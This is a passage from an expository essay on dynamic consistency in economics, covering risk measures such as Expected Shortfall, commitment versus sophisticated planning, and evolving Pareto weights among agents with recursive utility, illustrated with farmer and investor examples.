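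Ordinary monotonicity is enough to repair a plan that is optimal at date 0 but wasteful later, while keeping it optimal at date 0. The first repair replaces the rest of the plan at each date-1 node with a Pareto optimal one that leaves nobody worse off there, assuming one exists. No one's date-0 value falls, so the repaired plan is still optimal at date 0. The same repair is then made at date 2, and so on. Each repair leaves the values at earlier nodes unchanged, because the plan was already Pareto optimal at those nodes and the repair cannot lower anyone's value there.

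So without strict monotonicity, some date-0 optima are wasteful later, but others with the same date-0 values are not. The insurers can agree at the outset to share at d, and neither has any reason to object. A defender of the date-0 criterion can therefore treat the problem as one of choosing among ties. But the insurers can't tell from the date-0 values alone which of the tied arrangements to choose, so they have to look at the later nodes.

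### Still efficient, but not still welcome

Even with strict monotonicity, an agent may later wish to return to their own endowment. Suppose one toss decides the weather for both seasons, and the farmers agree to split everything evenly. After a wet first season, Ruth knows that next season her land will yield 9 crates but she will get only 5 under the agreement. She would rather leave, even if she has already handed over this season's crates. The agreement is still Pareto optimal, because her departure would cut Omar's share from 5 crates to 1. The replacement argument covers only changes that leave nobody worse off, so it does not rule out a change that helps one farmer and hurts the other.

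A planner may also want to change the agreement. Epstein points out that a planner who maximises a fixed weighted sum of recursive utilities generally does not have a recursive preference. Once the season turns out wet, the planner's ranking may still depend on what the farmers would have received in a dry one. If the planner starts again at that point with the original Pareto weights, a different division may be best. The original division is still Pareto optimal there, but under weights that have changed since date 0.

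## Judging at the first date without a recursion

Many planning criteria have no underlying recursion, including Expected Shortfall (ES) applied once and the Selden–Stux form. Someone who reapplies such a criterion at a later node may find that the plan that was best at date 0 is no longer best. The meaning of a date-0 test depends on whether they commit to the original plan, choose one that allows for what they will want later, or switch to a recursive criterion.

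### A plan that the investor abandons

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, describe an investor who has wealth 1 and two periods in which to invest it. In each period a safe asset keeps its value, and a risky asset doubles or halves with equal chance. The investor values final wealth at

½ × (its average) + ½ × (its average in the worst 5 percent of cases).

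There are four equally likely paths, so the worst 5 percent is just the worst outcome.

At date 0 the best plan is to put half the money in the risky asset. If the asset doubles, the investor has 1.5 and puts all of it in the risky asset. If the asset halves, the investor has 0.75 and puts none of it in the risky asset. Final wealth is then 3 with probability ¼ and 0.75 otherwise. The average is 1.3125, the worst outcome is 0.75, and the plan is worth 1.031, compared with 1 for never investing.

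The first gamble is worthwhile only because of the second. On its own, each unit in the risky asset raises average wealth by 0.25 and lowers the worst outcome by 0.5, so it reduces the value by 0.125. But after a rise, the investor can gamble everything and still end with at least 0.75, which is no worse than what an early fall would have left. The second gamble therefore raises the average without lowering the worst outcome.

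Once the rise has happened, an early fall is no longer possible. The same criterion, applied to what lies ahead, gives 1.3125 for the gamble and 1.5 for the safe asset, so the investor drops the plan and chooses the safe asset. Final wealth is now 1.5 after a rise and 0.75 after a fall. At date 0 that prospect was worth 0.9375, less than never investing.

### Binding oneself, or planning around oneself

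Robert Strotz described two ways to avoid this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56). One is precommitment, or arranging matters now so that one cannot depart from the plan later. The other is consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those one will carry out. In the now standard terms, which Kubler and colleagues use, a resolute agent follows the first plan, a sophisticated agent works backwards from what they will later choose, and a naive agent takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again at each date.

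A sophisticated investor knows that they will hold the safe asset in the second period, whatever happens in the first. The first gamble is therefore worth taking only if it is attractive on its own, and it isn't, so this investor never buys the risky asset.

| Investor | In the risky asset at date 0 | In the risky asset after a rise | Value at date 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolute | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.031 |
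| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Naive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9375 |

Commitment can never do worse than consistent planning by the date-0 criterion, because the sophisticated investor chooses from a smaller set of plans. Here the sophisticated investor would give up about 3 percent of their wealth for a contract that forced them to take the second gamble, because the freedom to sell after a rise makes them worse off.

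The case for consistent planning is that it needs no such contract and never relies on a choice that the person won't make. But Kubler and colleagues point out that in general no well-defined utility function describes what a sophisticated agent does. They measure that agent's welfare with the first date's utility function, though the agent later departs from its rankings.

Commitment is also harder for several people than for one. In Donaldson and Selden's example, Ruth and Omar both gain from a trade after a wet season that they would have refused to write into their agreement at date 0. A contract lets each hold the other to the original terms, but it does little when both want to change them, since neither will complain. An outsider would have to forbid the trade to keep them to their date-0 optimum.

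### Risks already borne

Perhaps the investor is wrong to start afresh after the rise, as Mark Machina argued in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). An agent who departs from expected utility does not value each branch separately, so, in his view, it begs the question to evaluate the remaining branches as if those that did not occur had never existed. A risk that someone has run is part of their history, like yesterday's dinner, and can affect what they want now.

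His best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss. The son points out that his mother preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. Her refusal is sensible and keeps her to her plan, but it depends on a branch that is no longer possible, the one in which the son won.

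The investor needs to remember very little to keep taking past risks into account. Rudloff and colleagues calculate the average outcome in the worst 5 percent of cases as the highest value, over all thresholds z, of z minus 20 times the average shortfall below z. At date 0 the best threshold is 0.75. If the investor keeps this threshold for good, then after a rise they can stake everything without any risk of ending below 0.75, so there is no shortfall to penalise and they gamble as planned. After a fall any gamble risks a shortfall, so they stay safe.

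However, 0.75 is the wealth that a fall would have left, and the fall didn't happen. Another investor who starts with 1.5 and one period to go faces the same assets with the same odds, and by the same criterion should hold the safe one. Rudloff and colleagues cite Alexander Shapiro's principle that decisions should not depend on scenarios that one already knows cannot happen, which rules out letting the 0.75 affect the choice. They add that one can doubt whether the committed investor's later objective makes any economic sense.

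The mother's case is easier to defend than the investor's. Giving the daughter the treat after a fair toss is arguably a different outcome from giving it to her outright, and if the description of the outcome includes the toss, we can evaluate the mother's choice without considering the branch that did not occur. It is less clear what the investor gains from having once been at risk. They might care about it, but then the criterion should have included more than final wealth.

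Edward McClennen's defence of commitment, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), relies less on what past risks feel like. His resolute chooser adopts a plan and later treats having adopted it as a reason to carry it out, without needing a contract or other device. The argument for being resolute is practical, since the resolute investor gets a plan worth 1.031. The sophisticated investor could get that plan only by paying for a device, and the naive investor does worst of all. Even after a rise, the resolute investor's position is worth 1.3125 by the criterion they would use then, while the sophisticated investor still has 1.

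But after a rise the choice is between 1.3125 and 1.5. Resolute people do better on average from date 0, which is a reason to become resolute, if one can, but it doesn't follow that carrying out the plan is the better choice once the asset has doubled. McClennen denies that whether to become resolute and whether to carry out the plan are separate questions, since a person who expects to reopen every plan cannot really make one. Someone who thinks that rational choice depends only on what can still happen will not find this convincing. I know of no neutral way to settle the disagreement by example, since each side evaluates the example by its own standard.

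### What the inconsistency costs

Rudloff and colleagues use the date-0 criterion to value both the plan and what a naive investor ends up doing. The loss is the difference between the two values as a share of the plan's value. In the two-period example it is (1.031 − 0.9375)/1.031, or 9.09 percent. They then vary the number of periods and the weight on the worst 5 percent of cases, which was ½ above.

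| Weight on the worst cases | 2 periods | 5 periods | 10 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 2.60% | 0.63% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 9.09% | 29.24% | 28.12% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 40.78% | 51.80% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10.81% | 67.58% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 63.09% |

At weights of 0 and 1 the loss is always zero, because an investor who cares only about the average has a consistent criterion, and one who cares only about the worst cases never plans to invest in this example. At weights between 0 and 1 the loss can be very large. With a weight of ½ it levels off at about 28 percent, because the naive investor departs from the plan only near the end, holding half in the risky asset with two periods left and nothing with one left. Average wealth grows by 12.5 percent over those two periods, when it could have grown by 56 percent.

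Rudloff and colleagues propose nesting the criterion, so that the investor applies the half-and-half mixture one step at a time and never plans anything they will later refuse to do. They think people avoid such criteria mainly because the numbers are hard to interpret, so they prove that each number is a certainty equivalent for the portfolio.

In the example, the nested investor never buys the risky asset, however long the horizon, because the asset is always unattractive over a single step. With two periods, this is better than naive behaviour by the date-0 criterion, 1 against 0.9375. With ten periods, it is far worse. Holding the risky asset throughout is then worth about 4.7, since average wealth grows to 9.3. The best plan is worth at least as much, so a naive investor who loses 28 percent of the best plan's value still gets at least 3.3, while the nested investor gets 1. An advocate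 of nesting can reject the date-0 criterion, but the percentages in the table also rely on it, so the advocate can't then use them to argue that an investor should switch to nesting.

### The nearest consistent measure

An insurer that prefers ES taken once might look for the closest nested measure. Iancu and colleagues work out how close it can get when losses are never negative. ES at level ε can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 1/ε, while two nested steps at levels ε₁ and ε₂ can multiply it by up to 1/(ε₁ε₂). For these losses, the nested measure is therefore guaranteed not to exceed the single one if and only if ε₁ε₂ is at least ε.

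With two periods, ten equally likely branches at every node, and a level of 10 percent, the best nested measure that never exceeds the single one uses a level of √0.1, about 32 percent, at both steps. The single measure can be up to 3.2 times as large. For example, if the insurer loses 1 at every outcome that follows just one date-1 node and nothing elsewhere, ES taken once is 1 and the nested figure is 0.32.

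The best nested measure that never falls below the single measure uses 10 percent at the first step and the worst case at the second. It can be ten times too large. If the insurer loses 1 in only one of the hundred final outcomes, ES taken once is 0.1, but the nested measure is 1. Iancu and colleagues find that in two-period problems of this kind, the best lower bound is always closer to the single measure than the best upper bound is, though the lower bound is much harder to compute with more periods.

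They also characterise the tightest coherent and consistent upper bound for any number of periods. To construct it, one collects every set of one-step probabilities that the original measure allows at each node and permits all combinations of them. For ES at level ε, the bound uses the worst case at every node whose probability is 1 − ε or less, which at a level of 10 percent means every node that is at most 90 percent likely. An insurer that wants to be consistent and never report less than its old figure therefore has to assume the worst almost everywhere after the first step. Alternatively, it could keep the single measure and scale it up. Iancu and colleagues noted in 2012 that the Basel rules already had banks multiply a ten-day Value at Risk by three.

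Designers of sequential decision algorithms also have to choose between a single risk measure of the total return and a nested one. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which action to take in each state, usually to maximise the average total. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, instead maximise a single spectral risk measure of the total, which is a weighted average of ES at several levels, partly because nested measures are hard to interpret. Their algorithm estimates the whole distribution of returns, uses it to set how much each final return counts, finds the best policy for those settings, and repeats. The policy takes into account the reward collected so far, much as the committed investor remembers 0.75. Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, but not that the algorithm reaches the best policy. In a simulated trading task,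 agents trained on the worst half of returns averaged 0.27 on that measure. Agents that applied the measure afresh at every step, a method that optimises neither a single nor a nested measure, averaged 0.14. On the worst fifth, the step-by-step agents did slightly better (−0.17 against −0.21). In a harder lunar-landing simulation, an agent trained on an equal mixture of the average and the worst fifth scored 14.6 on that mixture, while a standard risk-neutral agent scored 4.2, but scores varied by about 15 between training runs, so this is weak evidence. Moghimi and Ku also compute the attitude to risk that a policy implies later on. In one example, concern for the worst 40 percent of returns becomes concern for the worst 50 percent at one node and the worst 25 percent at another.

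### Where the disagreement does not arise

Kubler and colleagues instead look for decisions in which an inconsistent criterion never leads to a choice that contradicts an earlier plan. They want a preference to be dynamically consistent, to separate attitudes to time and risk, and to allow indifference to when uncertainty resolves. Standard models cannot do all of this for streams in general. Kreps and Porteus proved that a recursive preference with this indifference must be expected utility, which uses one function for both attitudes. The Selden–Stux form allows the separation and the indifference but is not dynamically consistent.

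Now suppose Ruth lives on savings instead of a crop. At date 1 she has 12 if the season was wet and 4 if it was dry, with equal probability. She spends part of it and invests the rest until date 2. She has Selden–Stux preferences with square-root utility over dates and no discounting. For risk she uses the harmonic mean, so an even chance of a or b is worth 2/(1/a + 1/b) to her. After either season, the investment triples or shrinks to 0.6 of its value with equal probability. The harmonic mean of 3 and 0.6 is 1, so each unit she invests is worth one sure unit at date 2.

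1. At either node Ruth wants to spend half. After a wet season she spends 6 and invests 6, and after a dry one she spends 2 and invests 2.
2. Seen from date 0, her spending at date 1 is 6 or 2, which is worth 3. Her spending at date 2 is 18, 3.6, 6 or 1.2, which is also worth 3. Her utility is √3 + √3 ≈ 3.46.
3. She can't do better at date 0. However she divides her savings, the certainty equivalents for the two dates add up to at most 6, the harmonic mean of 12 and 4, and an even split of 6 maximises the sum of the square roots.

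Date-2 spending is worth the same multiple of date-1 spending in both branches, so the tree works like a single path without risk, on which her preferences are consistent. The plan that is best at date 0 is therefore also the one she wants at each node.

Now suppose the investment doubles for certain after a wet season, and the dry branch stays as it was. At the wet node Ruth wants to spend 4 and have 16 at date 2, which gives her a utility of 6. Spending 7 and having 10 gives only 5.81. At date 0 she ranks these choices the other way, because the first gives 3.52 and the second 3.59. With a gamble worth 2 in the dry branch, raising 10 to 16 in the wet branch adds little to the certainty equivalent for date 2, so at date 0 she plans to save less. After a wet season the dry branch is no longer possible, so she no longer has this reason to save less.

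Kubler and colleagues prove this in general for power functions. The agent's choices are consistent if and only if the certainty equivalent return on the best portfolio is the same at every node on a given date. This return may change from one date to the next. Independent and identically distributed returns satisfy the condition. When the condition holds, the agent also makes the same choices as one with constant-elasticity recursive utility. In Ruth's first case, the recursive agent treats "6, then a gamble worth 6" as a steady 6 and the dry branch as a steady 2. The harmonic mean of 6 and 2 is again 3.

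The three properties all hold here because the problem is narrow. Kubler and colleagues note that effectively no new information arrives as time passes, and that the available plans exclude those in which the agent learns the outcome early. An agent who values early news therefore behaves the same as one who doesn't, because neither can get it. The result is still useful in practice because, when consumption growth is independent over time, an economist can replace recursive utility with the Selden–Stux form and get the same asset prices, with a timing premium of zero instead of 9.5 percent.

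When returns violate the condition, Kubler and colleagues measure the loss by comparing sophisticated with resolute choice. They use returns that Melino and Yang fitted to historical data, a horizon of 60 years and a risk aversion of 10. The loss is about 1 percent or less for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 0.75, close to the range that one recent study of individual expectations supports. For an elasticity of 1.5, the value in Bansal and Yaron's model, they report a loss of about 4 percent in their introduction and about 7 percent in their detailed results. In more artificial examples, the loss reaches about 8 percent when the risk-free rate swings between −30 and +30 percent, but stays below half a percent when the rate swings between −10 and +10 percent.

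These losses look much smaller than those of Rudloff and colleagues, but part of the difference comes from whether the agent foresees the disagreement. In the two-period portfolio example, a sophisticated investor, who foresees it, loses about 3 percent relative to commitment, while a naive investor, who does not, loses 9 percent.

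## Dividing resources among people with recursive utility

A planner might divide the crop by maximising a weighted sum of the farmers' recursive utilities. If the planner starts again later with the same weights, they will often want a different division, even though neither farmer has changed their mind. Since the 1980s economists have avoided this by letting the weights change from one date to the next. All the later weights follow from a single judgement at date 0, so the planner doesn't make a new judgement at each date.

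### The planner's problem

The planner gives each agent i a Pareto weight θᵢ. The weights add up to one, and none is negative. The planner then chooses the feasible allocation that maximises

θ₁U₁ + θ₂U₂ + … + θₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is agent i's value at date 0. Anderson notes that varying the weights produces every Pareto optimal allocation.

The weights can reflect wealth rather than a view about who matters more. If people can trade claims on every node at date 0, the market outcome also solves a planner's problem, and among people with the same preferences, those who start out richer have larger weights. Ruth's weight can simply reflect how much land she brings to the agreement. Dumas, Uppal and Wang (1997), in *Efficient Intertemporal Allocations with Recursive Utility*, point out that economists often compute a planner's optimum only as a shortcut to a market equilibrium, a method that goes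 back to Takashi Negishi.

Now suppose the planner moves a little of the crop from Omar to Ruth at one node. Her utility at that node rises by her marginal utility, u₁′(c₁), for each crate. Her value at date 0 rises by that amount times M₁, which measures how much one more unit of utility at this node adds to her utility at date 0. Omar loses in the same way. At an optimum the planner can't gain from a small move in either direction, so at every node

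θ₁M₁u₁′(c₁) = θ₂M₂u₂′(c₂)

If both farmers have additive utility, M at a date-t node is βᵗ times the node's probability. If they also have the same β and the same beliefs, M₁ and M₂ are equal and cancel. The ratio of their marginal utilities is then the same at every node, so what each eats depends only on the total crop at that node, not on the path that led to it.

Real households don't seem to share income like this. Anderson cites studies in which consumption also depends on health and employment, and in which changes in consumption follow changes in income. Other economists have explained such findings by supposing that people have private information or can't insure against everything. Anderson instead drops the assumption of additive utility, while keeping full information and complete markets.

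For an agent with risk-sensitive utility, M is a product of one factor for each step from date 0 to the node. Differentiating the recursion gives the factor for a single step:

βπ exp(σU′) / E[exp(σU′)]

where π is the probability of the next node, U′ is the agent's utility there, and the expectation covers all the nodes that could have come next. If σ is zero, this is just βπ. If σ is negative, the factor is above βπ at nodes where the agent is badly off and below it at nodes where the agent is well off. A unit of utility at a bad node is worth more to this agent at date 0 than its probability alone would suggest.

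### A poor crop and a good one

Suppose date 1 is the last date and the total crop then is 10 or 20 crates, with equal probability. Ruth and Omar have equal weights and logarithmic utility. Ruth is risk-sensitive with σ = −1, and Omar has additive utility.

Since exp(−log c) = 1/c, Ruth's factor at each node is β × ½ × (1/c)/K, where K is the average of 1/c over the two nodes. Omar's factor is β × ½. The marginal utility of c crates is 1/c, so the planner's condition becomes

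(1/c) × (1/c)/K = 1/(total − c), or total − c = Kc²

where c is Ruth's ration. This has to hold at both nodes with the same K, and the solution is K ≈ 0.148.

| | Poor crop (10 crates) | Good crop (20 crates) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's crates | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| Omar's crates | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| Ruth's share | 55% | 44% |
| Ruth's M divided by Omar's | 1.23 | 0.77 |

If both had additive utility, they would split either crop evenly. Here Omar in effect insures Ruth. She gives up about 1.3 crates when the crop is good to get an extra half crate when it is poor. Both gain at date 0, when the plan is worth 6.75 sure crates to Ruth and 7.12 to Omar, compared with 6.67 and 7.07 if they always split evenly.

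The planner's condition says that the later division is the same as if the planner had used the weights

θᵢₜ = θᵢMᵢₜ / (θ₁M₁ₜ + … + θₙMₙₜ)

in a simple one-date problem. After a poor crop Ruth's later weight is 1.23/(1.23 + 1) ≈ 0.55, and after a good one it is 0.77/(0.77 + 1) ≈ 0.44. With logarithmic utility, the weights equal the shares of the crop.

Seen from date 0, there is, as Anderson says, "only one vector of Pareto weights", and it applies at all dates. M, the value that each agent puts at date 0 on utility at a given node, varies instead. A planner who arrives at date t and works out the rest of the plan afresh can use the later weights, which reflect no new judgement about who should get what, and will reach the same plan.

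They do carry a record of the past. Add a second season with the same two possible crops, and let β be 1. Ruth's shares are then:

| First crop | Ruth's share of it | Her share of a poor second crop | Her share of a good second crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 54% | 59% | 47% |
| Good | 45% | 50% | 39% |

Ruth gets 5.9 crates from a second crop of 10 if the first crop was poor, and 5.0 if it was good. With additive utility she would get the same amount in both cases. The planner still doesn't have to remember the whole history, because the current weights contain everything in it that affects the rest of the plan.

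The formula for the later weights works only if at least one person's date-0 value responds to what happens at the node. For the two insurers with nested Expected Shortfall, M is zero at the node where they could have shared the loss, so the formula gives 0/0.

### How economists learned to compute the weights

The condition could be solved directly in the two-node example, but it is much harder to solve in a long tree because M depends on the utility each agent expects at later nodes. That utility depends on later rations, which in turn depend on M.

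Lucas and Stokey (1984), in *Optimal growth with many consumers*, broke this circle for economies without risk. In the version for uncertain economies that Anderson uses, the planner starts each date with the current weights and does the following:

1. Divide today's crop, and promise each agent a level of utility at each of the next nodes, so as to maximise the weighted sum of utilities now.
2. Check that the promises can be kept. For every possible set of weights, the weighted sum of the promises must not exceed the most that a planner with those weights could achieve from that node on.
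3. Find the weights for which the promises use up all that is possible. These are the weights for the next date.

The planner's best achievable sum appears on both sides of this equation, so Anderson starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing.

Lucas and Stokey also studied what happens to the weights in the long run. In Backus and colleagues' version of the problem, two people with additive utility share a constant income, and one is more patient. The ratio of the patient person's weight to the other's grows at every date by the ratio of their discount factors, so the patient person eventually gets almost everything. Lucas and Stokey found conditions under which both people keep a share. The main one is increasing marginal impatience, meaning that people discount the future more as they become better off. A person whose weight grows then becomes less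 patient, which stops the weight from growing further. In 1988, Jess Benhabib, Saqib Jafarey and Kazuo Nishimura studied how efficient allocations change over time in an economy with production, also without risk.

Kamhon Kan extended the method to uncertainty in 1995. He justified the recursive calculation for agents with stochastic recursive preferences and proved that the check in step 2 is equivalent to the promises being feasible. Backus and colleagues use Kan's and Anderson's work to show that even if two agents treat time identically, their weights will generally change over time if one is more averse to risk.

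In continuous time, Darrell Duffie, Pierre-Yves Geoffard and Costis Skiadas proved in 1994 that an allocation with the highest weighted sum exists whenever every agent's aggregator f(c, V) is concave. Under further conditions, they showed that the planner can divide consumption at each moment by maximising

λ₁f₁(c₁, V₁) + … + λₙfₙ(cₙ, Vₙ)

where each weight λᵢ starts at θᵢ and grows at the rate ∂fᵢ/∂V. For an additive agent, f(c, V) = u(c) − bV, so the weight shrinks at the constant rate b. If all the agents are additive and share the same b, their relative weights never change. For other recursive agents the rate depends on how well off they are.

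These methods require the planner to keep track of every agent's utility as well as the weights. In a 1997 paper published in 2000, Dumas and colleagues reduced the problem to one unknown function, the planner's maximum. They extended to uncertain economies Geoffard's idea that a recursive utility can be written as a discounted sum, minimized over all possible paths of the discount rate. The planner then chooses consumption to maximize the weighted total of the agents' utilities, and chooses the discount rates to minimize it. Each agent's weight shrinks at that agent's discount rate, and each agent's utility is the derivative of the planner's maximum with respect to that agent's weight. Dumas and colleagues proved that this problem has a solution if and only if the problem set out by Duffie, Geoffard and Skiadas has one.

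Tam and colleagues place all this work in what they call the myopic tradition, and its objective is always a sum of date-0 values. But a planner who uses these methods also solves a new problem at each later node, with weights that follow from those chosen at date 0.

### Who still has a share in the long run

Over many seasons, Ruth's insurance usually lowers her weight relative to Omar's. In the one-season example, the ratio of her weight to his is multiplied by 1.23 after a poor crop and by 0.77 after a good one. These multipliers average 1, so the expected ratio stays constant, but one poor crop and one good crop together multiply the ratio by 0.95. If the multipliers stayed the same, a hundred seasons with fifty of each crop would leave the ratio at about 7 percent of its starting value. The average stays at 1 only because of rare histories with many more poor crops than good ones, after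 which Ruth's relative weight is very large.

Anderson proves that this happens generally when the total keeps fluctuating and everyone has the same discount factor and correct beliefs. If at least one agent with a positive weight has additive utility, the weights of all the risk-sensitive agents tend to zero with probability one, so in the end the additive agents consume everything.

To explain the result, he treats M as a set of beliefs. Dividing M by the discount factors gives numbers that add up to one at each date, like probabilities. Ruth shares risk as if she had additive utility and thought a poor crop 61 percent likely. She resembles someone who spends a large part of their wealth on a bomb shelter and canned food, and who will be better off than the neighbours if there is a nuclear war but will have lost the money if there isn't, which is likely in any given year.

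This doesn't mean that Ruth made a mistake, because at date 0 she prefers the plan to an even split and doesn't care about her weight as such. But Anderson admits that the market version of the outcome has unappealing features. A person whose weight tends to zero must at some point have sold all their future income, and if many people were in this position, they might start a revolution and cancel the contracts.

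The decline can also be extremely slow. In one of Anderson's numerical examples, total consumption stays within 5 percent of its average, and if a planner starts a year with equal weights, they change by at most about 0.0011 by the next year. He plots the weights for a version with rare disasters and windfalls over ten million periods, treating each as a year. For economies like these, the result tells us very little about what happens within a few generations.

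If everyone is risk-sensitive, the outcome depends on the shape of u:

- With logarithmic utility and the same σ, the weights never move. With two agents whose σ differs, the weight of the more risk-sensitive one tends to zero.
- With u(c) = c^ρ/ρ and ρ between 0 and 1, there is one set of positive weights at which the weights stop moving. Two agents with the same ρ end up there from any start at which both have some weight, provided that the total is independent from one date to the next. If they also have the same σ, they end up equal, even if one begins much richer.
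- With ρ below 0, such a set of weights still exists, but it is unstable. In Anderson's simulations, one agent ends up with everything.

Let ρ be −1, and let Ruth have σ = −2 and Omar σ = −1, so Ruth is more risk-sensitive. Their weights stay constant if Ruth's is 0.8 and Omar's is 0.2. In the simulations, Ruth eventually got the whole crop when her weight started at 0.9, and nothing when it started at 0.5. Her weight can't cross 0.8, so its starting value determines who ends up with the crop.

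The sign of ρ determines whose utility swings more when the crop changes. If ρ is above 0, the richer agent's utility swings more, so that agent buys more insurance and on a typical path loses weight, and the gap closes. If ρ is below 0, the poorer agent's utility swings more, and the gap widens.

### Mistaken beliefs and a second good

The market selection hypothesis is the idea that markets gradually eliminate people with inaccurate beliefs. Alvaro Sandroni, and later Lawrence Blume and David Easley, proved a version of it for agents with additive utility when total income is bounded above and stays away from zero. If the agents are equally patient, those with the least accurate beliefs lose their wealth in the long run. Anderson's result is closely related because Ruth's risk-sensitive utility makes her act like a pessimist with additive utility.

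Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that the hypothesis can fail when the agents have recursive utility. He studies two agents who have the same Epstein–Zin preferences but disagree about how fast total income grows. Under many plausible parameter values, both survive, meaning that neither agent's share tends to zero. Under others, only the agent with the less accurate beliefs survives.

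Borovička (2013), in an earlier version of the paper, explains how a mistaken agent can survive. Suppose Ruth's beliefs are wrong and she has lost almost all her wealth. Prices now reflect Omar's beliefs, so many assets look mispriced to Ruth, and she expects to earn a high return by betting on them. The bets may do badly, but if her elasticity of intertemporal substitution is above 1, the high return she expects also makes her save more, and the extra saving can outweigh her losses. If Omar became poor instead, he would have the same reason to save.

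QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on this work, gives formulas for how fast each agent's share grows when it is close to zero. They become very simple if Ruth and Omar disagree only about a random signal that has no effect on total income, and Omar is right about it. Let R be their relative risk aversion and ψ their elasticity of substitution. When Ruth is almost out of the market, her share tends to grow if

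ψ > 1 + 1/R

and when Omar is almost out, his tends to grow if ψ > 1/R − 1. The size of Ruth's mistake appears in neither condition. With R = 10 and ψ = 1.5, the values in Bansal and Yaron's long-run risk model, both conditions hold, so both agents survive however wrong Ruth is. With additive utility ψ equals 1/R, so the condition for Ruth can't hold, and she loses everything in the long run.

If the agents disagree about total income itself, optimism also matters, because an optimist holds more of the risky asset and earns its extra return. When risk aversion is high enough, the more optimistic agent eventually holds nearly all the wealth, even if the other has more accurate beliefs. QuantEcon shows that in all these cases both agents can survive only if R is greater than 1/ψ, which is the same condition that makes them want early news. Economists who doubt that people would pay much for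 early news therefore have a reason to doubt that this mechanism keeps mistaken investors in the market.

Borovička's and Anderson's results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Borovička's agents have the same preferences but different beliefs, while the agents in Anderson's long-run theorems share the same correct beliefs but may have different preferences. In both settings, a single choice of weights at date 0 can lead to very different distributions later.

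The number of goods also matters, and Anderson's economies have only one. Tretvoll (2010), in slides on Riccardo Colacito and Mariano Croce's working paper *Risk sensitive allocations with multiple goods*, contrasts them with a two-good economy in which each agent prefers its own country's good. There the weights move even if both agents are equally risk-sensitive, and both agents survive. *Recursive allocations and wealth distribution with multiple goods* (Colacito, Croce and Liu, 2019) gives conditions under which the weights settle into a stable long-run distribution, where they keep moving but no agent disappears. The theorem that the risk-sensitive agents die out assumes one good, a shared discount factor and at least one additive agent, so it may not extend to trade between countries.

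### When the planner resets the weights

In the earlier example of a single season with a crop of 10 or 20 crates, the planner promised Ruth 55 percent of a poor crop. If the planner starts again after the crop turns out to be poor, there is nothing left to insure against. With equal weights, the planner then wants to split the 10 crates evenly, which takes half a crate from Ruth. Starting again after a good crop takes 1.3 crates from Omar. If the farmers anticipate this, they expect an even split whatever the crop, and at date 0 that is worse for both of them than the promised plan.

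No risk is needed for this kind of reversal. Suppose the farmers want to hold a harvest supper together. It will give each of them 3 units of utility if they hold it at date 1, or 4 if they wait until date 2. Ruth discounts by 0.9 per date and Omar by 0.5. Ruth wants to wait, both before and after date 1 arrives, and Omar never does. A planner with equal weights calculates as follows:

| | Supper at date 1 | Supper at date 2 | Planner's choice |
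| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged at date 0 | ½(0.9 + 0.5) × 3 = 2.10 | ½(0.81 + 0.25) × 4 = 2.12 | Wait |
| Judged at date 1, equal weights again | 3 | ½(0.9 + 0.5) × 4 = 2.80 | Hold it now |

The planner has changed their mind even though neither farmer has, because the average of the farmers' discount factors doesn't shrink at a constant rate as the delay grows. Over longer delays, Omar's share of the average fades and Ruth's patience dominates, so the group looks more patient about distant choices than about near ones.

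Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, reviews how general this is. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2014 and 2015 that if people with different discount factors share a common stream of consumption, any group utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either follow one person's preferences alone or be inconsistent over time. The inconsistency is a bias towards the present, as in the supper example. Stéphane Zuber had found in 2011 that a group's preferences can both respect unanimity and be stationary, meaning that they treat the same delay alike at every date, only if everyone has additive utility and the same discount rate. With more general forms of recursive utility, the group's preferences cannot meet both conditions even when everyone is equally patient.

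Alcalá traces the negative results to the assumption that the weights stay constant. He instead multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor at every date, then rescales all the weights to add up to one. This is the earlier formula for θᵢₜ in a case where M depends only on patience. At date 1 Ruth's weight becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64 and Omar's becomes 0.36. The planner's discount factor for the next step is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76, waiting is worth about 3.03, and the planner keeps to the plan. Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal had already found that weights must follow such a rule for the group to be consistent. Alcalá shows that the rule also follows from dividing consumption and savings efficiently among people with different discount factors.

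Yoram Halevy, whom Alcalá cites, showed that any two of three properties imply the third: stationarity, consistency, and time invariance, which means that the planner uses the same rule at every date. A group whose members have different discount factors isn't stationary, so the planner can keep the same rule by resetting the weights or keep choices consistent by moving them, but can't do both.

Consistency seems the better choice for the crop. Ruth's weight is high after a poor season because she gave up part of the crop in good seasons in exchange, and a planner who resets the weights takes away what she got in return. This argument for consistency is much weaker for the supper. Omar's weight falls to 0.36 at date 1 and would be about 0.05 by date 5, but he hasn't received anything in exchange, since both farmers always enjoy the same supper. His weight falls only because at date 0 he cared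 less about the later dates than Ruth did. When those dates arrive, he may care about them as much as she does, and he could reasonably ask why his opinion at date 0 should still count against him.

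## Optimality at every date when money can be moved freely between dates

In the supper example, neither farmer could pay the other to agree to a different date, but people who divide money losses can make such payments at any node. Tam and colleagues study such agents, whose nested risk measures may differ. Under their assumptions, the date-0 criterion does not determine when payments are made, which is their main reason for testing optimality at every date.

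### A loan of any size

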